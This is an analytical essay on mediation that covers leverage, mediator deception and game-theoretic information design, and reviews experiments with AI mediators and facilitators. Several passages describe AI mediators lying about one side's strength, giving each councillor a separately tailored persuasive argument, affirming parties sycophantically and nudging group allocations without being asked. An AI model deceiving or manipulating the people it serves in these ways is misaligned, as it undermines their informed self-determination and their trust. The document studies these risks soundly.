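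Beardsley tried to correct for this by modelling the choice of mediator and the outcome together. Having a great power as mediator made almost no difference to whether mediation succeeded in an ordinary analysis, but it raised the probability of success by about 55 percentage points in the joint model. There is a reason to doubt so large a change. The model estimated the correlation between the unmeasured causes of mediator choice and of success at −1, the lowest possible value, which Beardsley himself calls "not believable".

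The effect of leverage is also hard to separate from the power of the state using it. Great-power mediators were 29 percentage points more likely than other mediators to use leverage. When Beardsley controlled for the mediator's strength, leverage still predicted success in the crisis data, but its effect in the second data set was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by assigning mediators at random. *Cultural Contingencies of Mediation* reports one in which 110 people from the United States and Turkey negotiated a community dispute online in pairs. Some pairs had a computer mediator that suggested settlements, some had one that pressed them to agree with threats and rewards, and some had none. It found that pressure produced better results, both by objective measures and in the participants' own opinion, in pairs who described their dispute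 as difficult than in pairs with easier conditions. That fits the idea that leverage suits hard cases. But the experiment randomised only the mediator, not the difficulty, and averaged fewer than twenty pairs per condition. A simulated dispute also can't show whether an agreement would have lasted.

### Why agreements come apart

Beardsley (2008) proposes in *Agreement without peace?* that the trade-off arises because mediation can create artificial incentives to settle, which fade as the mediator's influence declines and the parties' demands change.

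Suppose Northbank would refuse anything below 55 units of water and Southbank anything below 50. Their minimums total 105 units, but the river yields only 100, so no deal is possible. The regional government then promises each town an annual grant, worth about five units of water to that town, for as long as they keep an agreement. Their minimums fall to 50 and 45, and they settle on 52 units for Northbank and 48 for Southbank. Three years later a new government cancels the grants. Northbank now gets three units less than its minimum without the grant, and Southbank gets two units less. Both towns would rather fight than keep the deal, although neither has broken a promise or changed its mind about how much water it needs to accept a deal without a grant.

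If a mediator only helped the towns find a deal that was already possible, the agreement would not depend on a temporary incentive. An agreement based on deception could be as fragile as one based on a temporary grant, though the crisis studies did not test this. If Northbank settled because it believed the lie about Southbank's supplies, it may want to reopen the agreement when it learns the truth.

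In *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), Beardsley illustrates the danger with Rwanda. Foreign governments pressured the parties to its civil war into signing the 1993 Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, the mediators' attention faded, and Hutu extremists outside the peace process used the opening to carry out the 1994 genocide. Leverage worked better in Bosnia, where the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke pushed through the Dayton Accords amid NATO bombing after gentler mediation had failed to stop the killing. But in 2013 Beardsley still saw a real risk of renewed ethnic conflict there.

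In Aceh, Indonesia, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari helped the government and a rebel movement reach an agreement without offering rewards or making threats. But the 2004 tsunami and the army's gains had already pushed both sides towards peace. Beardsley concludes that mediators should use leverage mainly to stop mass bloodshed, and that peacekeepers or long-term political and economic support can offset some of the later risks of using it. This conclusion does not settle whether similar reasoning could excuse deception.

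Researchers still disagree about how large the long-term risk is. Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed the evidence, and Beardsley responded in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021). Part of the disagreement is about how to measure durability. One measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a peace that has held so far will break down in the next year. Another is the survival rate, the share of agreements that have lasted at least a given time.

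One group of agreements can have a higher hazard rate than another even while more of its agreements are still in force. Imagine that agreements reached with leverage have a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in each of their first three years, while the mediator is still paying attention, and a 10 per cent chance each year after that. Agreements reached without leverage have a steady 6 per cent chance each year. From the fourth year on, the first group has the higher hazard rate. Yet after five years, 76 per cent of its agreements are still in force, against 73 per cent of the others. The order later reverses, and by the tenth year the figures are 45 and 54 per cent. A mediator could reasonably accept the higher risk of later collapse in exchange for better odds over the first five years.

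Beardsley accepts that survival rates make this choice clearer, and that the new analysis found a smaller benefit from lighter mediation than his own did. He maintains that almost all of his original conclusions hold, and that testing whether peace weakens because the mediator's influence fades still requires looking at changes in the hazard rate. The case that leverage produces signed agreements is therefore stronger than the case that lighter mediation makes peace last.

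### When mediators deceive

Leverage can be entirely open, as when a government announces what it will pay, but much of the criticism of mediators in civil cases is about what they do out of sight. The law professor James Coben, a longtime critic, titled a 2000 article "Mediation's Dirty Little Secret". His later essay *Barnacles, Aristrocracy and Truth Denial* (Coben, 2015) contrasts the profession's talk of self-determination and neutrality with what happens in many lawsuits, where "parties are literally locked away from one another".

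Separating the parties matters because each one learns about the other mainly through the mediator. If the mediator distorts the truth, nobody in the room can correct it. A party who settles because of a false impression has agreed to the terms, but the mediator has in effect made part of the decision. This is the strongest objection to deception, and it applies even when the settlement is good.

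Defenders reply that negotiators have never been fully open with each other. *The truth about deception in mediation* (Krivis, 2007) calls deception "the raw material which drives negotiation of litigated cases". A lawyer who opens at $500,000 may be willing to take $200,000, and the opposing lawyer assumes as much. Cooley's *Mediation Magic* compares mediators with magicians, which suggests the defence that parties to a mediation, like people who buy tickets to a magic show, have agreed to be fooled.

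That defence covers only tricks the parties expect. Colorado Lawyer's *From Gladiators to Counselors* points out that courts send people without lawyers to mediation, and these people may not know which exaggerations everyone else takes for granted. Parties who expect bluffing from each other also may not expect it from the mediator.

Selective disclosure is easier to defend, because mediators cannot keep confidences without it. Suppose Northbank has privately told the mediator that it would accept 47 units, and Southbank asks whether Northbank would go below 55. A truthful "yes" would betray Northbank's confidence. So would refusing to answer only when the answer is yes, because Southbank could infer the answer from the refusal. The mediator can avoid this by refusing to answer any such question and telling both towns about this policy at the start. But protecting Northbank's secret does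 not justify telling Southbank that 55 is Northbank's final position.

Feigned doubt is harder to judge. A mediator who privately thinks Northbank has a good case might still ask, "What if the court prefers Southbank's measurements?" The council may have spent months talking only to people who agree with it, and it is better to hear the weak points from a mediator in private than from a judge. The council can also examine the doubt and reply, because it comes as a question about evidence. These are good reasons for reality testing, but they don't justify saying "I think you'll lose" while believing the opposite. Even fair questions can steer the outcome if the mediator puts the hard ones only to the town that gives way more easily.

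To judge such cases, Coben and Love ask whether a tactic helps the parties understand their situation and decide for themselves, and whether it is consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process. Secrecy counts against a tactic, and so does having an effect that an experienced party would notice but a newcomer would miss. Serving biscuits passes this test, though it fails on Klenk's account. Secretly pumping the smell of baking into the room comes close to failing.

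Coben and Love discuss a mediator who presents one side's proposal as her own. People tend to undervalue an offer because it comes from an opponent, so the lie might help them judge it on its merits. That is a strong justification, but Coben and Love show that the lie is unnecessary. The mediator could raise the proposal as a hypothetical without saying whose it is, or ask the party whether it would think differently of the same offer from someone else. They also reject telling both sides that they got a good deal when the mediator thinks only one did, and are wary of using long silences on a stubborn party who finds silence unbearable.

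They approve of how the mediator Margaret Shaw appealed to a plaintiff's finances in a commercial case. During a break, he had mentioned that he was struggling to pay his mortgage. When the talks later stalled, Shaw reminded him that the sum on offer would pay it off. This was true and relevant, and he could weigh it for himself. It would have been more troubling if Shaw had thought the offer far too low and used his money worries to get him to accept it.

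### What changes when the mediator is an AI

An AI has no aid budget, but whoever runs it may have one. The Peace Science Digest describes a study of civil wars that distinguishes two kinds of leverage. Capability leverage comes from material rewards and punishments, while credibility leverage comes from information, knowledge of the conflict and a visible commitment to the peace process. An AI that had read every document in the river dispute could have a good deal of credibility leverage. If the regional government also made its grants conditional on accepting the AI's proposals, the AI would put heavy pressure on the towns while appearing only to make suggestions.

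An AI mediator that habitually favours quick settlements could affect tens of thousands of disputes, far more than a human mediator with the same habit. Human mediators have different habits, which may partly cancel out across the profession, whereas copies of one system will tend to err in the same direction. Regular users may also learn to exploit the system. A large landlord who meets the same AI in hundreds of deposit disputes can learn which arguments change its proposals, while each tenant meets it only once.

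A human mediator can be in only one room at a time, but an AI could hold a private caucus with every councillor in both towns at once and give each the argument most likely to work on that person. When a whole delegation hears the mediator together, a sceptical councillor can challenge a doubtful claim before the others accept it. Separate conversations remove that protection unless the councillors tell each other what they heard.

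An AI mediator could also stay involved after the parties sign an agreement. The HD Centre's *It ain’t over ’til it’s over* reports a common criticism that mediators get a deal and leave others to implement it. Zartman and Touval wanted mediators to remain as observers, but accepted that they "cannot chaperone forever". If towns had agreed on how to share a river, an AI could monitor the river gauge for years at little cost and call them back to negotiate when the level dropped. It could not replace the peacekeepers or the money that some agreements depend on.

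Finally, an AI can keep a complete record of what it told each side, whereas a human mediator's caucus may leave only notes and conflicting memories. If Northbank suspected that the AI had lied about Southbank's supplies, an investigator could look up the message and the figures the AI had at the time. But Northbank might not be able to use the record. Tetunic, an American law professor, discusses state laws that stop parties from presenting evidence of misconduct in mediation. The record would also contain everything the towns had admitted in confidence, so a leak could do more damage than an indiscreet human mediator could.

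## Controlling what each side knows

A mediator who can't offer money or make threats can still change a town's decision by changing what the town believes. Economists call the study of this kind of influence information design, and Bergemann and Morris use the term for both one-sided persuasion and mediation between parties with secrets. Its models leave out anger, history and habit, but they make it possible to calculate what honesty, discretion and lying would each achieve.

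### One decision about a blockade

Suppose Southbank is either strong, with supplies for three months, or weak, with supplies for three weeks. Northbank doesn't know which, but puts the probability that Southbank is strong at 0.3. A blockade is worth +1 to Northbank if Southbank is weak and −1 if Southbank is strong. Settling is worth 0 either way, and Northbank settles when it is indifferent.

With no mediator, Northbank expects a blockade to be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which is better than 0, so it always blockades. If Northbank believes that Southbank is strong with probability *b*, a blockade is worth (1 − *b*) − *b*, or 1 − 2*b*. Northbank will settle once *b* reaches 0.5, so a mediator who wants a settlement has to raise *b* from 0.3 to at least 0.5.

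Now suppose a mediator knows the state of Southbank's supplies and always reports it truthfully. In the 30 per cent of cases where Southbank is strong, Northbank settles and gets 0. In the other 70 per cent, it blockades and gets 1, so its expected payoff is 0.7. Truthful reports raise Northbank's expected payoff by 0.3 because it avoids the blockades that would have failed. But the bridge still closes 70 per cent of the time, which would disappoint a regional government that only wants it open.

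### Why Northbank may not believe a peacemaker

If that government's AI could send any message, and Northbank believed it, the AI would say "strong" every time. Northbank can work this out, so it ignores the AI, even when Southbank really is strong and the warning would have saved Northbank from a serious mistake.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) develops this argument in a model of bargaining between states. One state must decide how much to demand without knowing how costly its opponent would find a war. The mediator has some information about this, which may be wrong, and can pass it on. Larger demands make war more likely, so a mediator who only wants peace will always tell the state that its opponent is ready to fight. This gives even a mediator who is impartial about the terms a reason to lie.

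A mediator who partly shares the listener's aims is easier to believe. In the river dispute, suppose the mediator gives Northbank's payoff a weight of *w* and loses *k* if there is a blockade. When Southbank is weak, telling the truth leads to a blockade and gives the mediator *w* − *k*, while lying leads to a settlement and gives it 0. The mediator will therefore tell the truth if *w* is greater than *k*. When Southbank is strong, the mediator gets 0 for telling the truth and −*w* − *k* for lying, so it has no reason to lie. Northbank can believe a mediator who cares more about Northbank's gains than about the harm of a blockade. In Kydd's fuller model, a mediator can also be too biased, because an extreme partisan would encourage the state it favors to make demands that the state itself would think reckless if it had the same information.

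Kydd illustrates the argument with two crises. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept terms over Kosovo, and a Russian source said Moscow had told him to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Milošević could believe this because Russia was on his side. The cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, which gave Milošević other reasons to give in.

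Southbank might accept a mediator who favours Northbank because it hopes the mediator can bring Northbank to an agreement. Kydd adds that Southbank might also accept because refusing could look like an attempt to hide weakness. If Northbank would see a refusal that way, even a weak Southbank does better to accept and hope the mediator misjudges its strength. But Southbank would refuse if people took a refusal as a sign of confidence, so the result depends on how people in that setting interpret a refusal.

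A credible mediator can also make war more likely, because it will sometimes report that the opponent is weak. That report does harm when the listener would otherwise have made a generous offer. In Kydd's numerical example, mediation raises the probability of war by up to about three percentage points when the listener starts out cautious, and lowers it by up to about seven when the listener starts out overconfident.

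The most natural reply to Kydd is that mediators have reputations to protect. A mediator caught lying may not find work again, and Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments risk more by lying because their media are more likely to expose it. Kydd accepts that reputation could keep an unbiased mediator honest, but points out that a successful lie is hard to detect, because if Northbank settles, nobody finds out whether Southbank would have given in.

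Bias doesn't always make a mediator credible either. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* considers mediators who try to convince two parties that they can trust each other. In a single encounter, a mediator fails if it is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. To succeed, it has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not be too averse to conflict. A party deciding whether to believe a mediator therefore needs to know what the mediator wants and what it is trying to convince the party of.

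### Committing to a rule

The AI could become credible without taking Northbank's side if it could commit in advance to a rule about what it will say. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who does this. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask, and must then report the results in full. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but a well-designed investigation still leads the judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants.

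The same numbers work for the blockade. The AI announces that it will always say "strong" when Southbank is strong, and will also say it with probability 3/7 when Southbank is weak. Otherwise it will say "weak". Consider 100 such disputes:

- Southbank is strong in 30 of them, and the AI says "strong" in all 30.
- Southbank is weak in 70. The AI says "strong" in 3/7 of these, which is 30, and "weak" in the other 40.
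- Northbank therefore hears "strong" 60 times, and half the time it is true. Its belief rises from 0.3 to 30/60 = 0.5, a blockade is now worth 0, and it settles.
- Northbank hears "weak" 40 times. It is always true, so Northbank blockades and gets 1.

Settlement rises to 60 per cent, and Northbank's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The AI cannot raise settlement further by saying "strong" in more of the weak cases. If it did so in half of them instead of 3/7, Northbank would hear "strong" 65 times in 100, and only 30 of those would be true. Northbank's belief would rise only to about 0.46, which is too low for it to settle, so it would blockade every time.

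Because Northbank knows this rule, it understands "strong" to mean "there is an even chance that Southbank is strong", although having the AI call a weak town "strong" sounds like lying. The AI could say "I advise you to settle" instead without changing the calculation. It could also achieve the same effect with a deliberately crude investigation, such as a survey that counts Southbank's warehouses without checking whether they are full. If every strong town and three in seven weak ones have enough warehouses to pass, the AI can report the survey's result truthfully.

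The result depends on the strong assumptions that Northbank knows the rule, believes that the AI will follow it, and updates its beliefs correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitments to such rules exist in practice. For example, American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before they collect any data. A human mediator would find it hard to prove that she called a weak town "strong" exactly three times in seven. Outsiders could verify this for a simple computer program if they could inspect its code and random numbers. A language model that merely has the rule in its instructions offers much less assurance.

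### Hidden facts and hidden rules

If the AI always says "strong" but Northbank believes that it always tells the truth, Northbank settles every time and gets 0, compared with 0.4 with no mediator and 0.7 with an honest one. Once Northbank knows that the AI would say "strong" in any case, it learns nothing from hearing it, so its belief returns to 0.3 and it blockades.

| What the mediator does | Settlements | Northbank's expected payoff |
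|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0% | 0.4 |
| Always tells the truth | 30% | 0.7 |
| Follows the announced rule | 60% | 0.4 |
| Always says "strong", and Northbank trusts it | 100% | 0 |
| Always says "strong", and Northbank knows it | 0% | 0.4 |

Hiding facts from Northbank is different from hiding the rule. Under the announced rule, Northbank doesn't know whether Southbank is weak, but it knows how reliable the word "strong" is and can discount it. It could also ignore the AI and blockade, so it can expect at least the 0.4 it would get without a mediator. Northbank loses this protection with the trusted liar, because it doesn't know there is anything to discount.

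Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can commit to a rule does at least as well as one who communicates in any other way with a listener who understands the situation. In this example, a mediator who uses only information therefore cannot get Northbank to settle more than 60 per cent of the time unless Northbank is mistaken about something. A higher settlement rate would be a reason for suspicion, although in a real dispute nobody would know the payoffs precisely enough to calculate the limit.

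Northbank gains nothing from the rule even when it is announced, because its expected payoff of 0.4 is the same as it would be with no mediator. The AI has information that could be worth 0.3 to Northbank, and it uses all of that value to get more settlements. Northbank might reasonably ask for a more generous rule. If the AI called only one weak town in seven "strong", Northbank would settle 40 per cent of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.6. Anywhere between complete honesty and the original rule, each extra percentage point of settlement lowers Northbank's expected payoff by 0.01, because the extra settlements come from cases in which a blockade would have worked.

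Even the guarantee of 0.4 assumes that Northbank decides as one person. Suppose its council has three members, each from a different district, and they vote by majority on a settlement that would cost one district 3 and benefit each of the others by 1. If nobody knows which district would lose, each councillor expects (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or −1/3, from the settlement, and they all vote against it. If a mediator announces that it will find out which district would lose and publish the result, the settlement will always pass, because the two districts that gain will outvote the one that loses. Before the result is published, each councillor therefore expects −1/3 instead of 0, even though the mediator tells everyone the whole truth.

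The payoffs in the blockade example count only what happens to Northbank, so they can't show which mediator is best overall. They leave out harm to Southbank, to traders who use the bridge and to anyone who gets hurt. If each blockade did 2 units of harm to other people, the combined expected payoff would be −1.6 with no mediator, −0.7 with an honest one, −0.4 with the announced rule and 0 with the trusted liar.

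### When secrecy protects the weaker side

So far only Southbank has had a secret. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes in which each side knows its own strength but not the other's. Suppose the two towns are dividing 100 units of water, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A fight would waste 30 units. Equally matched towns would end up with 35 each, but a strong town fighting a weak one would get all 70.

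If the towns told each other the truth, a strong town facing a weak one would refuse anything less than 70. Weak towns therefore have a good reason to pretend to be strong. The mediator's solution is to hear each town in private and follow a rule that both know. For these numbers, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, give the rule that makes peace most likely:

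- If both towns say they are weak, the mediator proposes 50 units each.
- If only one says it is strong, the mediator proposes 70 units for that town and 30 for the other with probability 5/8, and 50 each with probability 3/8.
- If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes 50 each half the time. Otherwise it walks out, and they fight.

A strong town will accept 50 because it can't tell what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose Northbank is strong and both towns report honestly. In 16 such disputes, Southbank is weak in eight, and the mediator proposes an equal split in three of them. Southbank is strong in the other eight, and the mediator proposes an equal split in four of those. If the mediator proposes 50 each, Northbank therefore thinks there is a 3/7 chance that Southbank is weak. Fighting would give Northbank 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 units on average, so it has nothing to gain by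 refusing.

The mediator's threat to walk out removes a weak town's reason to lie. A weak town that claims to be strong might get 70 units, but the mediator might also walk out, leaving the town to fight a strong one and end up with nothing. Lying and telling the truth both give it 43.75 units on average.

The towns fight only when both are strong and the mediator walks out, so peace holds 87.5 per cent of the time. The best direct talks in which both towns are honest would keep the peace 80 per cent of the time, according to a formula by Hörner and colleagues. They also prove that such a mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. Most of the benefit goes to weak towns, which would expect only 17.5 units from fighting. A strong town expects 52.5 units from mediation, the same as from fighting.

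This mediator withholds facts, but both towns know that it does so and why. The hard part is being willing to abandon talks it could have saved. Without that commitment, Hörner and colleagues find, mediation may be no better than direct talks. An AI trained to produce as many signed agreements as possible would never walk out, and weak towns would soon learn they could safely claim to be strong.

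Casella and colleagues tested the theory with 144 participants, mostly students, who divided sums of money under these rules. In one condition they sent messages directly to each other. In another they reported to a computer mediator that followed the best rule, which was displayed on a screen throughout. When strong and weak players were equally common, the share of weak players who admitted their weakness rose from 31 per cent in direct talks to 57 per cent with the mediator. When only a third of players were strong, it rose from 30 to 64 per cent. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator in either version.

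Part of the reason is that even a little lying by weak players makes it better for strong players to refuse. If one weak player in ten pretends to be strong, a strong player offered 50 is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and fighting becomes worth about 50.3. In the experiment, far more than one in ten weak players failed to report honestly. Strong players refused less often than the theory implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. The players were anonymous students playing for small sums, and real towns might behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that a rule that works in theory may not work once people use it.

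### What a go-between can learn

Both Kydd's mediator and the AI in the blockade example start out knowing something about the other side. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask where such knowledge comes from. A mediator can inspect a warehouse or study satellite images, but it can't observe how much suffering Southbank's leaders would tolerate. It has to ask them, and they have the same reasons to exaggerate to the mediator as to Northbank.

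Their example can be applied to a dispute over a river. Northbank has a 40 per cent chance of winning all 100 units of water in a fight, which would do it damage equivalent to losing 10 units. The damage to Southbank is equally likely to be 10 or 50, and only Southbank knows which. Northbank can demand 50 units, which Southbank will accept in either case, or 90, which Southbank will accept only if the damage would be 50. Demanding 90 gives Northbank 90 units half the time and a fight worth an average of 30 the other half. The overall average is 60, which is more than 50, so Northbank demands 90 and there is an even chance of a fight.

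A mediator who could find out Southbank's true cost and convince Northbank of it would prevent every fight. But if Southbank expects the mediator to pass on its answer, it will always say that its cost is 10, because then Northbank will demand only 50. If Southbank expects the mediator to keep the answer private, it can safely be honest, but Northbank learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that the same problem arises in a wide range of bargaining situations, whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings it holds. A mediator who knows only what the parties choose to say can achieve no more than they could have achieved by talking directly.

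This doesn't contradict Hörner and colleagues, because the two models involve different secrets. Southbank's strength affects what Northbank would gain from a fight, so a mediator can make Northbank more cautious by keeping it uncertain about that strength. Southbank's tolerance for suffering affects only how Southbank itself weighs a fight. Real disputes usually involve both kinds of secret, and neither proof shows which matters more in a particular case.

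The evidence gives Fey and Ramsay some support. They cite a study by Savun in which the predicted chance of successful mediation was about 40 per cent for mediators with good independent information and about 1 per cent for mediators with none. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, which can also give the mediator leverage. Fey and Ramsay also cite an experiment with 212 students who negotiated a simulated border dispute. Only mediators who could offer rewards or threaten punishments improved the students' payoffs. But mediators who only passed on information did get more agreements than the students reached by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such mediators add nothing.

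An AI that has read only what the two councils typed is therefore in a much weaker position than one with access to river gauges and delivery records. Even Southbank's supply figures are doubtful evidence, because Southbank may have chosen them to impress.

The parties may also have more to learn about their own positions, which Fey and Ramsay assume each side knows from the start. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models parties who begin unsure how much a settlement is worth to them and gradually find out through private meetings while the mediator proposes terms. In that model the parties always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. An AI could similarly help Northbank work out how much water it would need in a dry August, without telling it anything about Southbank.

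## AI in live negotiations and group discussions

Disputants get angry, overlook good trades and forget what they heard earlier, though models of what a mediator should reveal assume that they act rationally. An AI mediator can help during talks by calming people, suggesting trade-offs and restating what they have said. Experiments with live participants, most published in 2026, suggest that it can also shift the outcome without anyone intending it.

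### Calming emotion

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch tested calming and trade-offs together in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people in the United States played a seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need a mediator. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were online workers, not trained professionals.

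The researchers had another language model score each message for emotions such as anger, fear and sadness, with each message's scores adding up to 1. They then compared what sellers wrote just before and just after each intervention. With the AI mediator, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on average. It did not change significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but this rise was not clearly larger than in the other two groups.

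These scores measure the emotion in sellers' messages, which may differ from what sellers felt. In a sample of the same messages, people's ratings for anger correlated moderately with the model's (0.58), but their ratings for sadness and fear hardly correlated with the model's at all. The safest reading is that sellers wrote less angrily after the AI spoke, though some may have hidden their anger. Calmer messages also did not clearly lead to more agreements. Talks broke down in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

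Hale and Gratch review research showing that anger can win concessions in ordinary deal-making. In disputes, it more often provokes anger in return and makes both sides less willing to compromise. But anger also shows the other side and the mediator what a person cares about, and in one survey they cite, most mediators encouraged the parties to express their emotions freely. An AI that calms people as soon as they get angry may never find out what the dispute is about.

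Suppose a Northbank councillor is so furious at the word "liars" that she won't read Southbank's offer of a seasonal schedule. Calming her helps her judgement, because she can then consider the offer. But suppose she is furious because Southbank promised to close its intake last August and kept it open. That anger reflects a fact she should weigh before signing, since Southbank may break its next promise too. If the AI soothes her until she stops asking for a guarantee, it has removed a justified grievance along with the anger. It could avoid this by adding the broken promise to the list of issues, suggesting a break, and coming back to the promise afterwards.

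In the jersey experiment, one seller was angry that the buyer had posted a bad review without first asking to return the jersey, which is a reasonable complaint. If a seller like this becomes calmer, the emotion score improves in the same way whether the buyer has dealt with the complaint or the seller has given up on it, so the experiment can't show which happened.

Comforting people can also harden their positions. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking privately for eight to ten minutes with an AI or a professional mediator. The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the professionals. On a five-point scale, students' average rating of the disputed issues' importance rose by 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by 0.36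 after they talked to a professional.

The study was small and did not isolate the effect of affirmation, so something else about the AI may explain the difference. But people who keep hearing that their demands are reasonable could plausibly see less need to give any up. If an AI did this in both towns' caucuses, the councils could feel better but end up further from agreement.

### Proposing trade-offs

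A dispute over several issues often contains a deal that neither side has noticed. Before the talks, each seller in the jersey experiment divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered, and the mediator could see both sides' points. The AI buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its bad review online. Suppose a seller puts 20 points on refusing the refund and 60 on getting the review removed. Trading a full refund for removal of the review gives the buyer 57 points and the seller 60, for a total of 117. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the buyer gets 14 points and the seller 20, for a total of 34.

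The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. The AI's suggestions were also more concrete. In one message it offered a choice of two packages, one of which combined an apology from the buyer, changes to the seller's review and a 20 per cent store credit. One human mediator told both sides only that they would have to compromise.

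It is less certain that the parties gained from this. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trade-offs on a scale from 0, when both sides weigh the issues in the same way, to 1, when they care about entirely different things. The AI's advantage over human mediators, in the two sides' combined points, grew by about 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra room. This result was marginal, with a p-value of .056, just above the usual cut-off of .05. The corresponding result was significant for the seller's own points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

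Even a firm result would have supported only narrow conclusions. This analysis left out the sellers who had no mediator, so it can't show whether the AI made anyone better off than having no mediator. A walkout scored zero for both sides, so the combined score mixes how often people settled with how good their deals were. The buyer was also a language model, which may respond to another model's neat packages more readily than an angry customer would.

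A proposed trade-off can also reveal what a party said in confidence. If Northbank has told the AI in caucus that it fears running out of water in August, and the AI then proposes that Northbank get nearly all the August water and very little in May, Southbank can work out what Northbank needs most and demand more for it. This risk grows as the AI gets better at understanding the parties. In Bergen and Kraus's study, the AI's estimates of what students wanted had about a third less error than the professionals' estimates. The AI should therefore ask Northbank before making a proposal that depends on something Northbank said in confidence.

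Mediators in the jersey experiment had instructions to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible. The AI still intervened about seven times per dispute, only slightly more often than the humans, but it used far more of those interventions to propose terms. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation. Towns that had asked only for a facilitator would then get proposals they had not agreed to receive, though they could see these proposals and reject them or ask for different ones.

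### Restating what people said

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that repeating people's own words back to them can affect the outcome of a discussion, even though it seems far less intrusive than proposing a deal. Its two studies had a total of 879 participants, who met online in groups of three to divide real donations worth $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members chose a split individually, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then chose again. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the money went.

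The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models that had only a short instruction to help the group agree on a split. The second, with 675 people, compared two AI facilitators against having no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion. The other, which its designers called principles-based, looked for common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and responded mostly with questions. Both had instructions to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own.

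Neither the summarising AI facilitator nor the principles-based one significantly improved agreement compared with unfacilitated discussion. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising one and 26.4 with the principles-based one. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement. Participants nevertheless preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard. But they did not share turns more equally with a facilitator, and they rated feeling heard at an average of 4.4 out of 5 with either one and 4.5 without.

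The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Compared with unfacilitated discussions, the average share for the Global Fund for Women, one of the nine charities, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Nobody had asked the facilitators to reduce its share. The fund still received $838, slightly more than an equal ninth of the total, so the facilitators did not turn people against it.

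Parisi and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation and noticed that facilitators often repeated splits that participants had suggested, including unusual ones. One group in the first study was choosing between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One participant had given the orphans 20 per cent, and another had given them nothing but offered to change. The facilitator repeated both splits, and the first participant then offered to switch to the second. The facilitator asked whether everyone would be comfortable giving the orphans nothing, and repeated that split in three more messages until all had agreed. But it had also asked twice whether there was a case for giving the orphans something, and everyone in the group preferred animals, so they might have agreed on that split anyway.

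Repeating a proposed split could make it an anchor that pulls later proposals towards it. Suppose three engineers are discussing how much of the river Northbank should get. Two of them suggest 50 and 52 units, and the third says 62 in a moment of irritation and never defends it. The group might forget the 62. But if the AI writes, "So far we have proposals of 50, 52 and 62 units", the middle of the range becomes 56 units instead of 51. The summary is accurate, and leaving out the 62 would also be a kind of steering. The AI could reduce the problem by asking the third engineer whether 62 was a serious proposal before writing it down.

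The charity result calls for caution. The researchers designed the second study to detect changes in agreement, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a shift. The result for the women's fund was strong enough (p < .001) to survive a correction for that, but group members influence one another, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty. The study also had no human facilitator, so it can't rule out that a person who kept repeating people's proposals would have had the same effect.

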